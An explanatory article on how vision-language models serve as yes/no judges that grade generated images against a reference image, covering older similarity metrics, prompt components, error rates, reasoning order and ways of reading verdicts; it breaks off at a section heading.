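# Vision-language models as yes/no judges of generated images against a reference image

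## What a yes/no image judge does and why it is used

A yes/no image judge is an AI model that grades the pictures another AI model makes. It receives the task, a picture of the right answer and the generated picture, and answers yes or no to whether the generated picture is correct. Researchers use these judges to score image generators on tasks that have a correct answer, such as solving a puzzle, completing a pattern or drawing a molecule.

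In a maze puzzle, for example, an image generator gets a printed maze and an instruction to draw the route from entrance to exit on it. The judge gets three images: the empty maze, the same maze with the correct route drawn in by people, and the generator's attempt. It should answer yes if the two routes are the same, and no if the generator's line takes a different turning, cuts through a wall or is missing. The colour and thickness of the line do not matter. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, built a test of this sort with 280 visual puzzles, 18 of them mazes, and used Google's Gemini-3-Flash as the judge.

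Gemini-3-Flash is a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text as input and writes text. A VLM that grades another model's image is called a judge. The instruction to draw the route is the question, the solved maze is the reference image, and the generator's attempt is the candidate image. The judge's yes or no, which some researchers record as true/false or 1/0, is the verdict. In some other tests, the reference image shows a subject instead of an answer. For example, the generator may have to place a particular dog on a beach, and the judge checks whether it is still the same dog.

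The main reason to use a model as the judge is to save labour. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* that human grading is expensive and hard to reproduce. Chen and colleagues ran three generators three times each over their 280 puzzles, producing 2,520 images. The judge passed none of the mazes. Han, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ViGoR-Bench*, later trained an open image-editing model on 10,000 synthetic mazes and reported that its success rate on their own maze test, as judged by another VLM, Gemini-2.5-Pro, rose from 2 to 97 percent. Both results are counts of a judge's answers, so how well they show whether generators can solve mazes depends on how reliable the judges are.

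### Older measures

Researchers graded generated images automatically long before VLMs could, but the older measures were built for other purposes and fail on the maze.

The simplest image-similarity measure compares two images pixel by pixel and adds up the differences. Suppose the reference image shows a route through a maze, 2,000 pixels long and 4 pixels wide, and a generator draws the same route 12 pixels wide. About 16,000 pixels differ from the reference. A second generator gets the width right but breaks through a wall, replacing 100 pixels of corridor with a shortcut of 20. Only about 480 pixels differ, so the wrong answer scores as more than thirty times closer to the reference than the right one. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) explained that such measures treat every pixel as independent of its neighbours,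 so blurring a photograph, which people notice at once, barely changes the score. They collected 484,000 human judgments of similarity and found that the internal features of image-recognition networks matched them much better. But a maze solution with one wrong turning looks very much like a correct one, so even a better measure of visual similarity can miss the error.

A program written for mazes can grade a generated maze solution from its pixels. *MMGR* (2025), a benchmark of visual reasoning, includes one that picks out the drawn path, checks whether it crosses a wall (with some tolerance for blurry edges), widens thin lines to the width of a corridor and measures how much the path overlaps the solution. The program costs nothing to run and gives the same result every time. In one of the benchmark's examples, an image generator preserved the maze well but drew the path straight through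 the walls, and the program marked the image as a failure. A metro map or a molecule needs a different program, though, so a benchmark with twenty kinds of task would need many of them.

The second older measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced and which became a standard score for image generators. FID compares whole collections of images. A recognition network called Inception-v3 turns every image into a list of numbers, for a set of real images and for a set of generated ones (50,000 generated images in the original experiments). The method then reduces each collection to the mean of those numbers and their covariance, which records how they vary together, and measures the distance between the two summaries:

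$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance for the generated images, and $m_w$ and $C_w$ are those for the real ones. The formula does not compare each generated image with its own correct answer. If a thousand correctly solved mazes are shuffled so that every puzzle gets another puzzle's solution, every answer is wrong, but FID is zero, the best possible value, because the collection of images has not changed. Researchers still use FID widely, though there is some doubt about how well it measures even image quality. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) describes a case in which extra computation per image gave visibly sharper pictures but a worse FID.

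CLIPScore does grade images one at a time. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed it to grade captions, and others soon turned it round to grade images against their prompts. It rests on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and captions from the web, which converts an image into one list of numbers (an embedding) and a text into another. If $v$ is the image's embedding and $c$ the text's, the score is

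$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0),$$

so it rises as the two lists point in more similar directions. For its original job this worked well, and CLIPScore tracked human ratings of captions better than measures that relied on several human-written captions per image. What it captures is a loose resemblance of topic. Lin and colleagues note that CLIP tends to treat a sentence as a "bag of words" and confuses a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse. They also report its results on Winoground, a test in which each item has two images and two captions built from the same words in a different order. CLIPScore matched both pairs correctly in 7.8 percent of items, against 16.7 percent for random guessing and 85.5 percent for people. Any maze with a line through it resembles the words "a maze with the route drawn in" about equally well, whichever way the line goes.

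### From questions about the prompt to a picture of the answer

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) checks individual details of a generated image by turning the prompt into questions. A language model, GPT-3, reads the prompt and writes questions with known answers. A second language model filters out the questions on which the two disagree, and a visual question-answering model answers the rest from the image. The score is the share it gets right. For "a photo of three dogs", the questions might include "are there three dogs?" (yes) and "how many dogs are there?" (three). Across 800 images, TIFA scores had a correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, against 0.33 for CLIPScore. Hu and colleagues suspect that CLIPScore does worse because it compresses the whole image into a single embedding, whereas separate questions can each pick out a detail. A year later, Lin and colleagues asked just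 one question and used the model's probability of answering "Yes" as the score.

TIFA generates all its questions from the prompt, so it can't check whether the route drawn through the maze is the right one. The instruction to draw the route from entrance to exit supports the question "is there a route?", but the right route isn't in the prompt, so someone has to supply it.

Earlier work on text dealt with the same problem. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used language models to grade chatbots' answers. One of its grading prompts includes a reference answer and tells the judge to compare the chatbot's answer with it before giving a score out of ten. A reference image serves the same purpose when the judge grades a picture. Later, *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) tested VLMs as graders on tasks that combine images and text, and *Judge Anything* (2025) extended such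 tests to generated output in several media, including images.

Judges that compare a candidate image with a reference image became more common in 2025 and 2026. *GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests image generators on 1,000 drawing problems in the style of school and university exams, in subjects from chemistry to music. The judge, GPT-5, sees the correct drawing while it answers a list of yes/no questions about each candidate image, such as whether a molecule has exactly eight carbon atoms. Wang and colleagues added the correct drawing because some points of subject knowledge are hard for the judge to settle alone. They also explain that looks count for little in this kind of grading because one misplaced atom or reversed arrow makes a diagram wrong.

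Han and colleagues list nine evaluations of visual reasoning, including their own, and only five supply a reference image. In their tasks about physical scenes, such as sorting rubbish into the correct bins, an image generator made the starting picture, so there is no photograph of the finished job. The judge gets a written answer instead.

### Other ways to judge an image

"VLM as a judge" refers to several different jobs, and results for one may not hold for the others. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists the usual three as scoring one answer from 1 to 5, choosing the better of two answers, and ranking a batch. The yes/no judge with a reference image is not among them, but it is closest to scoring, with two possible values instead of five.

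A longer scale makes sense where quality comes in degrees. The judge used by Han and colleagues marks the intermediate steps of a solution from 0 to 100, because a generator can be partly on the right track, but gives the final image only a 0 or a 1 on each criterion. It is hard to say what a 3 out of 5 would mean for the final route through a maze. People also seem to agree more easily on closed questions. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Hu and colleagues found agreement of 0.67 when people rated images from 1 to 5, and 0.88 when people answered specific questions about images. The two tasks differed in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive. Yes/no judgments also lose information, because a route with one wrong turning gets the same no as a blank maze.

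A judge that chooses between two candidate images doesn't need a fixed standard. *Judge Anything* allows the answers "first", "second" and "tie", and repeats each comparison with the order swapped in case the judge favours a position. This suits a contest between two generators, but it doesn't show whether either of them solved the maze, because one of two wrong routes can still win. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* found that the leading VLMs of early 2024 agreed well with people on pairs but poorly on scores and rankings. A yes/no verdict is absolute, like a score, so good results on pairs are weak evidence that it can be trusted.

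A judge can also work without a reference image, as TIFA does, and for a prompt like "three dogs" it loses little by doing so. For a maze, however, the judge would have to find the route itself before it could grade the generated one, and VLMs have been bad at this. On Chen and colleagues' maze questions, when answers were given in words, the strongest model overall, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 30 percent and human adults scored 95 percent. Newer models may well do better, but with a reference image the judge only has to compare two drawn lines, which should still be easier than finding the correct one. In Han and colleagues' tests on final images, giving the judge a reference raised its accuracy against human experts from 70.5 to 78.6 percent.

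### Counting the judge's mistakes

Researchers test a judge by having people grade the same candidate images and comparing the verdicts. The judge and the people each answer yes or no, so there are four possible outcomes for each image. The counts below are invented, for 100 candidate images.

| | Humans: right | Humans: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: yes | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Judge: no | 2 | 48 | 50 |
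| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The 12 images that the judge passed and people called wrong are false passes. The 2 that it rejected and people called right are false fails. Agreement is the share of images on which judge and people give the same verdict, here (38 + 48) / 100, or 86 percent. (For the real judge in Chen and colleagues' puzzle test it was 96.1 percent.)

The false-pass rate is the share of images rejected by people that the judge passed, here 12 / 60, or 20 percent. The false-fail rate is the share of images accepted by people that the judge failed, here 2 / 40, or 5 percent. This invented judge is lenient, meaning that its false-pass rate is higher than its false-fail rate. Its leniency inflates the generator's score, since the judge passes 50 percent of the images and people accept only 40 percent. The false-pass rate is easy to confuse with the share of the judge's passes that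 are wrong, which is 12 / 50, or 24 percent.

The difference grows when the generator is weak. If the same judge, with the same two error rates, grades a generator that gets only 20 images in 100 right, it passes 19 of those 20 and 16 of the 80 wrong ones. Agreement drops only from 86 to 83 percent, but the generator's score is 35 percent where people would give it 20, and nearly half of the images that passed are wrong. A judge that answered no to every image would reach 80 percent agreement on the same set.

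## What the judge is shown: question, reference image, candidate image and criteria

A judge's rates of false passes and false fails depend partly on what it receives along with the candidate image. Chen and colleagues published the whole prompt for their puzzle judge. It names the puzzle type, repeats the question given to the generator, and introduces three numbered images: the empty puzzle, the reference image and the candidate image. It then gives a criterion for that puzzle type and some general rules. The judge must reply with one word, "True" or "False".

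The problems caused by leaving out each part are mostly inferred from the wording. For the reference image, Han and colleagues also measured the effect in their comparison.

### The puzzle prompt, part by part

A maze, its solution and an attempt at it look nearly alike, so the prompt has to identify each one for the judge. If the judge grades the reference image by mistake, every candidate passes. Han and colleagues seem to have worried about this, since many of their prompts warn the judge in capitals to grade the generator's output and "NOT the input or ground truth". They also put the candidate second and the reference last, unlike Chen and colleagues. Copying an instruction to grade "the second image" from their prompt into the puzzle prompt would make the judge grade the reference solution.

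The empty puzzle helps the judge separate the generator's marks from those already in the puzzle. Many puzzles contain printed circles, arrows or letters, and a judge that sees only the finished picture may mistake a printed circle for an answer. A careful judge could also work this out from the reference image, which contains the same circle, but the empty puzzle makes it easier.

A judge shown the empty puzzle could also check whether the generator altered it. Chen and colleagues tell the generator to leave the original unchanged and draw only on top of it, but they don't ask the judge to check this. A generator could therefore redraw the maze with a wall missing and still pass, as long as its line follows the reference route. Han and colleagues have a separate yes/no check for whether the generator preserved the puzzle. On their mazes, Google's Nano Banana passed it 38 percent of the time,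 compared with 96 percent for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. If the people who design a test want an altered maze to count as wrong, they have to include that in the criteria.

The question is probably the input this judge could most easily do without. The questions average 23 words, and the solution to a maze makes the task fairly obvious. But without the question, a judge may not be able to identify which feature of the reference is the answer. If the reference shows a red circle around one shape in a grid, the answer could be the shape's position, its colour or the number of shapes inside the circle.

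The criterion determines this. The criteria that Chen and colleagues wrote for their 21 puzzle types involve four kinds of comparison.

| What must match the reference image | Puzzle types | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| The option that the generator circled | Shadows, missing pieces, folded paper, rotated shapes and similar | 154 |
| Numbers, letters or counting marks | Counting patterns, clusters and blocks; filling in characters | 58 |
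| The path of a line | Mazes, tangled lines, metro maps | 42 |
| The elements that the generator marked | Finding the odd one out or the identical pair | 26 |

For more than half of the 280 puzzles, the judge only has to see which option is circled. That is much easier than following two lines through a maze, so the judge's 96.1 percent agreement with people comes from a mixture of easy and hard checks. Without a criterion, the judge has only the general instruction to decide whether two images show the same answer. In a counting puzzle, it would have to decide whether an image with all seven clusters circled, but no number 7, gives the same answer as a reference with the number written in.

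The rule about style prevents false fails. Chen and colleagues let the generator draw in any bright colour, so a correct route may be green where the reference route is red. A judge told only to check whether the images match could fail the route for its colour, so they tell the judge to "Focus ONLY on whether the ANSWER matches". The drawback is that the boundary of "style" is unclear. A wobbly line is a difference in style, but if it crosses a wall, the route is wrong.

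Another rule is that the judge must answer false when the generator's answer is unclear or missing. Generators sometimes return the puzzle unchanged, or draw a circle that covers half of one option and half of the next. Without this rule, a judge might pass such images, and the test would then reward vague drawing. With it, a correct answer occasionally fails because the line is too faint for the judge to follow. Chen and colleagues also tell the judge to answer false if a different option is marked. If the judge checked only whether the right option was circled, a generator could pass by circling every option.

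### Three roles of the reference image

All of these rules assume that the reference image shows the only correct answer. Reference images have at least two other roles, and the judge gives bad verdicts if its prompt was written for a different role.

| Role of the reference image | Example | What the candidate image must share with it | What may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only correct answer | A solved maze | The answer | Colour, line thickness, drawing style |
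| One good answer among several | A poster of a real building | The facts that the question requires | Angle, layout, details nobody asked for |
| A subject to preserve | A particular dog | Whatever makes it that dog | Pose, lighting, setting, anything the question changes |

Even when a task has one correct answer, the required precision varies. For a Sudoku grid, Han and colleagues tell the judge that every digit must match the reference exactly. A plotted curve only has to be "sufficiently close" to the reference curve, because two correct plots rarely match exactly. In a restored jigsaw, visible seams don't count as errors if every piece is in its place.

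Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat each reference image in their *Gen-Searcher* test as one good answer among several. They trained an agent to search the web for facts and photographs before an image generator draws the picture. To test it, they collected 630 prompts about things a generator may have to look up, such as landmarks, celebrities and scientific subjects. Gemini 3 Pro did the searching for the reference images, Nano Banana Pro generated them, and people checked the test items.

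The judge, GPT-4.1, scores each candidate image 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria instead of giving a single yes or no. Feng and colleagues tell it that the reference is "a strong reference implementation" and that the candidate may use a different camera angle or layout as long as it still meets the prompt. Under the puzzle rules, a judge would fail a correct picture of a cathedral for showing the building from the other side. Feng and colleagues also tell the judge not to assume that a detail is right if it is too small or blurred to check, which serves the same purpose as the puzzle prompt's rule about unclear answers.

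The judge checks the content of the scene mainly against the prompt, but it has to compare the main subjects' faces, clothing, emblems and key colours with the reference image, and any substantial mismatch scores 0. This makes sense for the shape of a real emblem, which is a fact, but less sense for the colour of a scientist's jacket if the prompt never mentioned one and Nano Banana Pro happened to make it blue.

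The results may include some of this effect, but they can't prove it. Nano Banana Pro drew the references, yet given only the prompts, it scored just 39 out of 100 for visual correctness on science and general knowledge, and 31 on popular culture and news. Feng and colleagues attribute its errors to a lack of image search. When their agent supplied photographs, it scored 45 and 43. The agent may have searched less well than Gemini 3 Pro did for the references, but some of the remaining gap to 100 could come from pictures that were correct but differed from the reference.

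### When the reference shows a subject

If the task is to put a particular dog on a beach, and the reference shows it on a sofa, a correct candidate image should differ from the reference almost everywhere. The judge has to ignore differences in setting, lighting and pose, but notice if a white patch has moved from the dog's left ear to its right. One reason to train a judge on examples is that general rules for which differences matter are hard to write.

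*REFVNLI* (2025) describes a judge built from PaliGemma, a small VLM with 3 billion parameters. The judge takes a reference image, a prompt and a candidate image, and gives two answers, each a 1 or a 0. The first is whether the candidate matches the prompt, and the second is whether it shows the same subject as the reference. The probabilities behind the two answers serve as scores.

Most of the training pairs came from video. If two frames of a scene showed the same dog, for example, the researchers cropped the dog from one frame as the reference, used the whole of the other frame as the candidate, and labelled the pair "same". The dog has usually moved between the frames, and the light may have changed, which trains the judge to ignore such differences. For pairs labelled "different", they matched the crop with a frame showing another dog. This gave about 339,000 image pairs.

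Two dogs in different videos often look very different, so the researchers also made harder pairs from about 16,600 still images and altered copies. They hid 30 to 50 percent of each subject and had an image model fill in the gap. They did this five times per subject and kept the version that had changed most. A bag might end up with a different pattern on its front while the rest of the photograph stayed the same. They then paired the untouched crop with the altered photograph as "different" and with the original photograph as "same".

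To teach the judge to check the prompt as well, they used Gemini to write a correct caption for each candidate image. They made wrong captions by swapping captions between images or changing one detail in a correct caption. This produced 1.2 million training examples in total, without manual labelling.

The researchers compared the judge with human labels on three existing sets of generated images. The figures below, for subject preservation, give the percent chance that a judge scores an image people accepted above one they rejected, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The other judge is GPT-4o with detailed instructions from the DreamBench++ benchmark.

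| Subject of the images | *REFVNLI* | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 85.7 | 79.4 |
| Animals | 79.4 | 74.5 |
| People | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| Two subjects in one image | 62.7 | 54.3 |
| Landmarks | 82.2 | 89.9 |

The small trained judge did better than GPT-4o on objects, animals and pairs of subjects, and about as well on people, though both did poorly on pairs. GPT-4o is an old model, so a current VLM might do as well as the trained judge. The measure also doesn't depend on the threshold a judge uses to separate yes from no, so it can't show how many false passes either judge would make.

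The trained judge did clearly worse on landmarks. *REFVNLI* offers two explanations: the training data contained no landmarks, and training on altered photographs may have made the judge too sensitive to small differences, which are hard to avoid when generating an image of a heavily carved building. If the second explanation is right, the training that helps the judge detect a changed pattern on a bag also makes it reject good images of cathedrals.

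The researchers also trained a version on subject preservation alone, and its score on people fell from 86.0 to 71.2. Learning to check the prompt apparently helped the judge check the subject too, which is plausible because the prompt determines which changes are legitimate. If the prompt is to show the bag in green, a change of colour is correct. *REFVNLI* lists such requested changes among the cases its judge still handles badly, along with references and candidates in different artistic styles.

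Such conflicts are common in tests designed around them. *VIF-Bench* (Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026) gives generators up to seven reference images and visual instructions, such as an arrow showing the direction of the light. In 438 of its 1,241 tasks, a reference image shows something that an instruction may override. For example, a person photographed in neon light may have to appear lit from the front. A judge that treated the reference as the correct answer would penalise the generator for following the instruction.

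Oshima and colleagues deal with this by scoring the subjects and the visual instructions separately, each out of 10. For the subjects, the judge compares identity, shape, texture and lettering with the references. A missing or replaced subject reduces the score to 1, and a subject that fails to match in recognisable detail limits it to 6. On 168 images, GPT-5's subject scores correlated with people's at 0.73, and people's scores correlated with one another at 0.75. So a general-purpose VLM with explicit rules can come close to human consistency on this check, at least when it grades on a scale.

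### How much a reference helps

Han and colleagues measured the effect of giving the judge a reference, using a random sample of 1,080 final images from their benchmark's results. Each image had up to four yes/no checks, which made 4,272 graded items. Three human experts scored the same items using the same inputs and templates, and the average of their scores served as the correct grade. The judge then graded every item three times with references and three times without.

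| | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| Final images: agreement with experts | 70.5% | 78.6% |
| Final images: mean error | 0.294 | 0.213 |
| Intermediate steps: agreement with experts | 68.0% | 73.3% |
| Intermediate steps: mean error | 0.319 | 0.267 |

The mean error is the average gap between the judge's score and the experts' score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lower two rows come from 540 sequences of intermediate images or video frames, with 1,064 graded items. For these, Han and colleagues counted the judge and experts as agreeing when their scores fell in the same third of the 100-point scale.

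On final images, the reference removed a little over a quarter of the judge's disagreements with the experts. That figure may understate how much the reference helps with the most important check, whether the answer is right. The published figures appear to pool that check with three others: whether the puzzle or scene survived, whether the generator followed the rules, and whether the picture is clean. Only the answer check is a direct comparison with the reference. If the whole gain came from that check, agreement on it would have risen by about 32 percentage points.

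The 8-point gain reflects giving the judge the answer in some form, not only as an image. Tasks about physical scenes had only written answers, tasks about school subjects had written answers and sometimes an image as well, and mazes, Sudoku grids and most other puzzles had only an image. Han and colleagues do not give separate figures for these groups. A written answer might help just as much as an image for sorting rubbish into bins, where a sentence can describe the result completely. It would probably help less for a maze, where a written route would be a long list of turns.

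### When a correct image differs from the reference

A reference can also lead the judge to reject a correct image for being different from it. In the puzzle prompt, the criterion for mazes includes the line "Different route = FALSE". Suppose a maze has a free-standing block of walls in the middle, so the route can pass it on either side. If the reference route goes left and the generated route goes right, the judge's instructions require it to answer no, even though the generated route reaches the exit without crossing a wall.

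If one maze in ten had two correct routes but its reference image showed only one, a generator that solved every maze but chose between the routes at random would score about 95 percent instead of 100. Comparing the judge's answers with people's might not reveal the problem, since people who grade with the same reference and rule will also answer no when the generator draws the other route.

The usual remedy is to choose questions with only one answer. Han and colleagues generate their mazes with a program that ensures a unique solution. Chen and colleagues had two experts review each question independently, and dropped any question whose answer the experts still disagreed about after revision. Their reference images also reflect the consensus of three annotators. Using only questions with one answer works well for puzzles but excludes most of what people want from image generators.

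Another remedy is to take the criteria from the question. Wang and colleagues, who grade exam drawings, give each drawing an average of 6.9 checklist questions based on the prompt. GPT-5 drafted the questions and people revised them. A question about the number of carbon atoms has the same answer whichever way round the molecule is drawn, so a rotated copy can pass despite looking different from the reference. Wang and colleagues also chose this method because a judge with one general instruction often overlooked some of the prompt's requirements.

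For the maze, the equivalent checklist questions would be whether the line starts at the entrance, ends at the exit and crosses no walls. These questions accept every valid route, but the judge gets less help from the reference because it has to inspect the whole line. A benchmark can use both methods. Han and colleagues ask whether the generator obeyed the rules and, separately, whether its answer matches the reference. On their mazes, Nano Banana Pro passed the first check 50 percent of the time and the second 11 percent of the time. Each maze has one solution, so alternative routes can't explain the difference. It probably comes from lines that stay inside the corridors without solving the maze, or from the judge's own errors. In a test where several answers are possible, a person should look at the images that pass the first check and fail the second.

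In open-ended tasks, the reference may not be the best answer available. Oshima and colleagues ran recent generators on MultiRef, an earlier benchmark for combining several reference images, in which a VLM scores image quality, instruction following and fidelity to the sources. GPT-Image-1.5 averaged 0.848, while the benchmark's own correct images averaged 0.771. The researchers conclude that the benchmark leaves little room to tell the best generators apart. Asking a judge whether a candidate matches this kind of reference is also risky, because the judge could fail images that are better than the reference.

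### Relying on the reference too much

Some references are wrong, and a judge that follows them will fail correct images and pass images that repeat the mistake. These errors matter more as generators improve. If 2 percent of the references in a puzzle test are wrong, a generator that solves a quarter of the puzzles loses about half a percentage point. A generator that solves all of them loses two points, and the test can no longer distinguish it from one that actually gets 2 percent of the puzzles wrong. People who grade from the same faulty references will agree with the judge.

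A correct reference could also mislead the judge into false passes. If the reference shows the route turning left at the second junction, the judge may report that the candidate's line turns left there too, when it goes straight on. A reference that is too narrow produces false fails instead.

Research on judges of written answers gives indirect evidence for this risk. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* examines VLMs that grade text about an image, and uses plain questions about the image to distinguish two reasons they accept false statements. Sometimes the judge had misread the image. In other cases it described the relevant detail correctly when asked directly, but still accepted a plausible false statement while grading. Those experiments used misleading text, so they don't establish that a reference image has the same effect, but a picture labelled as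 the correct answer could plausibly be just as persuasive.

A benchmark's designers can test for this with little effort. They can submit the empty maze as the candidate image, along with the correct reference, and count any yes as a false pass. They can also replace the reference with a different route through the same maze and resubmit a correct candidate. A judge that compares the images should now answer no. If it still answers yes, it is either solving the maze itself or not looking closely at the lines. To catch subtler copying, they can ask the judge to describe the candidate's route before and after it sees the reference. If the second description is closer to the reference, the judge is reading the reference's route into the candidate.

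## Reasoning before the verdict

A written description of the route can help the judge only if it comes before the verdict. A VLM writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the images, the prompt and the text already written. If the judge first writes that the generated line turns right at the second junction, where the reference turns left, that sentence becomes part of the input for the verdict. If the verdict comes first, it depends only on the images and the prompt, and any reason the model adds afterwards cannot affect it.

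Let $x$ be the images and prompt, and $r$ the reasoning. A judge that reasons first writes one $r$ out of the many it could have written, then chooses a verdict that fits $x$ and $r$ together. Over many runs, its chance of answering yes is

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(\text{yes} \mid x, r).$$

The verdict therefore depends partly on which reasoning the judge happens to write.

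The model may in effect have settled on an answer before it writes anything, so that even reasoning placed first only defends that answer. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence against this. The researchers had a language model read the reasoning that VLMs wrote on a test of visual reasoning, and looked for where the text began to support an answer. The early parts were typically uncertain, and explicit support for the correct answer started to appear about midway. But this evidence comes only from the text, so it can't rule out that the answer was already fixed inside the model.

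A judge's reasoning can be visible in its reply, hidden, or absent. Many recent VLMs write a long "thinking" passage before they reply, and the company that runs the model may withhold it or show only a summary. A one-word reply may follow a thousand words of reasoning or none, and readers can't tell which from the prompt alone. Some prompts tell a judge to think step by step "internally" and return only the verdict. Only a model with a thinking stage can do that, because other models have nowhere to write the steps.

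### Three output formats

The puzzle judge's one-word reply leaves no visible reasoning for anyone to check, although its model, Gemini-3-Flash, can think before it replies.

*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model differently. It has 235 tasks that people find easy and AI models often fail, such as drawing a dog with five legs, and about a third ask for an image. The judge compares the image with written criteria, starting with a brief analysis. It can run Python code to count objects or check colours, and it ends with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect.

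In *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) studied how an image generator uses a reference image. They blocked some of the generator's internal connections and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to judge whether the output had kept or lost a property of the reference, such as its colour. The judge replied with one line of JSON containing a "pass" field, which was 1 or 0, followed by a "reason" field of at most 25 words.

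| Judge | What it writes, in order | If the image doesn't settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle judge | Verdict only | False |
| Santelmo and colleagues | Analysis, optional code, verdict | No rule for images |
| Ge and colleagues | Verdict, reason | 0, with the reason "cannot determine" |

The JSON format puts the verdict before the reason, so the model could reason before deciding only if its hidden thinking was switched on. Swapping the two fields would fix this. The order may not have mattered much here, because seeing whether a chair is still green takes little reasoning, but it could matter a lot for judging a maze.

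Defaulting to no for unclear images is strict only if yes always means success. In this study, some questions ask whether the output has lost the colour, and others ask whether it has kept it. An image that the judge can't decide about gets a 0 either way, so it counts as "not lost" under one question and "not kept" under the other.

### Getting the verdict out of the reply

A program then has to turn the reply into a yes or a no. This is easy when the reply is one word, but in a longer reply the program has to search for the verdict, and a careless search can reverse it. For example, a case-insensitive search for "correct" also matches "incorrect". Taking the last grade in the reply is safer than taking the first, which the judge may have mentioned and then rejected.

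*Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that, in a test of language models on probability questions, many answers implied a result without stating it clearly, which made automatic text searches unreliable. The researchers had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, grade the answers and end with a fixed phrase, "Judgment: Correct." or "Judgment: Incorrect." Its decisions matched people's on 99 of 100 sampled answers. A second model could also extract the verdict from an image judge's analysis when the judge doesn't follow the required format.

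Developers can also train a model to follow a format. In *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?* (2026), the model must put its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections. During training, a reply in the wrong format receives no reward, even if the answer is right.

Some replies will still have no readable verdict, for example because the judge reached its length limit mid-analysis. Counting these as no is simplest, but it penalises the generator for the judge's failure. If 40 of 100 images are right and the judge's replies to 5 of those are cut off, the generator scores 35 percent instead of 40, even if every other verdict is correct. Excluding the images without a verdict can also distort the score, since the judge probably writes its longest analyses about the hardest images.

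Santelmo and colleagues retry failed requests to the models they test up to five times, then count a missing answer as wrong. That is reasonable for a model under test, which is supposed to produce an answer. For a judge, it would be better to retry, have a person judge any images still without a verdict, and report how many there were. A reply of "cannot determine" differs from a missing answer because the program can read it, and it may mean that the generator drew something too vague to pass.

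### Reading the probability of "yes"

A program can also skip the written verdict. Before a VLM writes "yes" or "no", it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and these probabilities contain more information than the word it ends up writing. Lin and colleagues built their one-question method, VQAScore, on this. For an image $i$ and a text $t$, the score is

$$\text{VQAScore}(i, t) = P(\text{“Yes”} \mid i,\ \text{“Does this figure show ‘}t\text{’? Please answer yes or no.”}).$$

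The model may also spread its answer over several spellings, such as "Yes" and "yes", and give some probability to tokens that are neither yes nor no. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, use a formula that deals with both:

$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{Y}{Y + N}$$

Here $Y$ is the total probability of all the tokens that count as yes, and $N$ is the total for those that count as no. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.50, "yes" 0.10 and "No" 0.20, the result is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75.

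Gulati and Wunder call the written verdict a "one-bit degradation" of this number. Maze solutions that score 0.55 and 0.98 both get a yes, but the number shows which one a person should check first. It also lets a benchmark's designers correct a lenient judge by requiring 0.8 for a pass instead of 0.5. They would need some human-graded images to choose that threshold, because a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean the judge is right 80 percent of the time.

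The probability of a yes answer is especially useful when a model says yes too readily. Lin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, answered yes to 80 percent of the questions whose correct answer was no. The questions came from an earlier method that splits each caption into parts and uses the model's written answers. On Winoground, the test with pairs of images and reworded captions, that method matched both pairs correctly in 15.5 percent of items, slightly worse than guessing. VQAScore reached 29.8 percent with the same model. Part of the gain may come from asking one question about the whole caption, but a model that nearly always says yes can still give the correct caption a higher probability than the wrong one.

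A good way of reading the answer can't make up for poor vision, however. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the probability of "Yes" from a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to choose between a correct and an incorrect description of an image. The model chose correctly in 97 percent of cases on a test of object location, but in only 70.5 percent on one of the counting tests, where guessing would give 50. On exam drawings, Wang and colleagues found that VQAScore failed to capture whether an image was correct.

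Some companies don't release token probabilities, and Gulati and Wunder mention a commercial service that returns only the 20 most likely tokens. Their experiments also show that the probability of yes leaves out some of what the model has computed. They had three open language models solve mathematics problems and judge their own solutions, then trained a small classifier on each model's internal activity as it gave its verdict. When a person could check only 5 percent of the answers, using the classifier to choose them caught between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than using the probability of yes. But the classifier needs access to the model's internals and a set of labelled answers, and it was worse at ranking right and wrong answers when it was trained on one set of problems and used on another.

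A judge can give both written reasoning and a probability. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does this in two turns. The model first explains its answer, then gives the answer alone in reply to a second message, so the program can read the probability at a known position. The drawback is that the reasoning changes the probability.

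### Whether written reasoning makes judges more accurate

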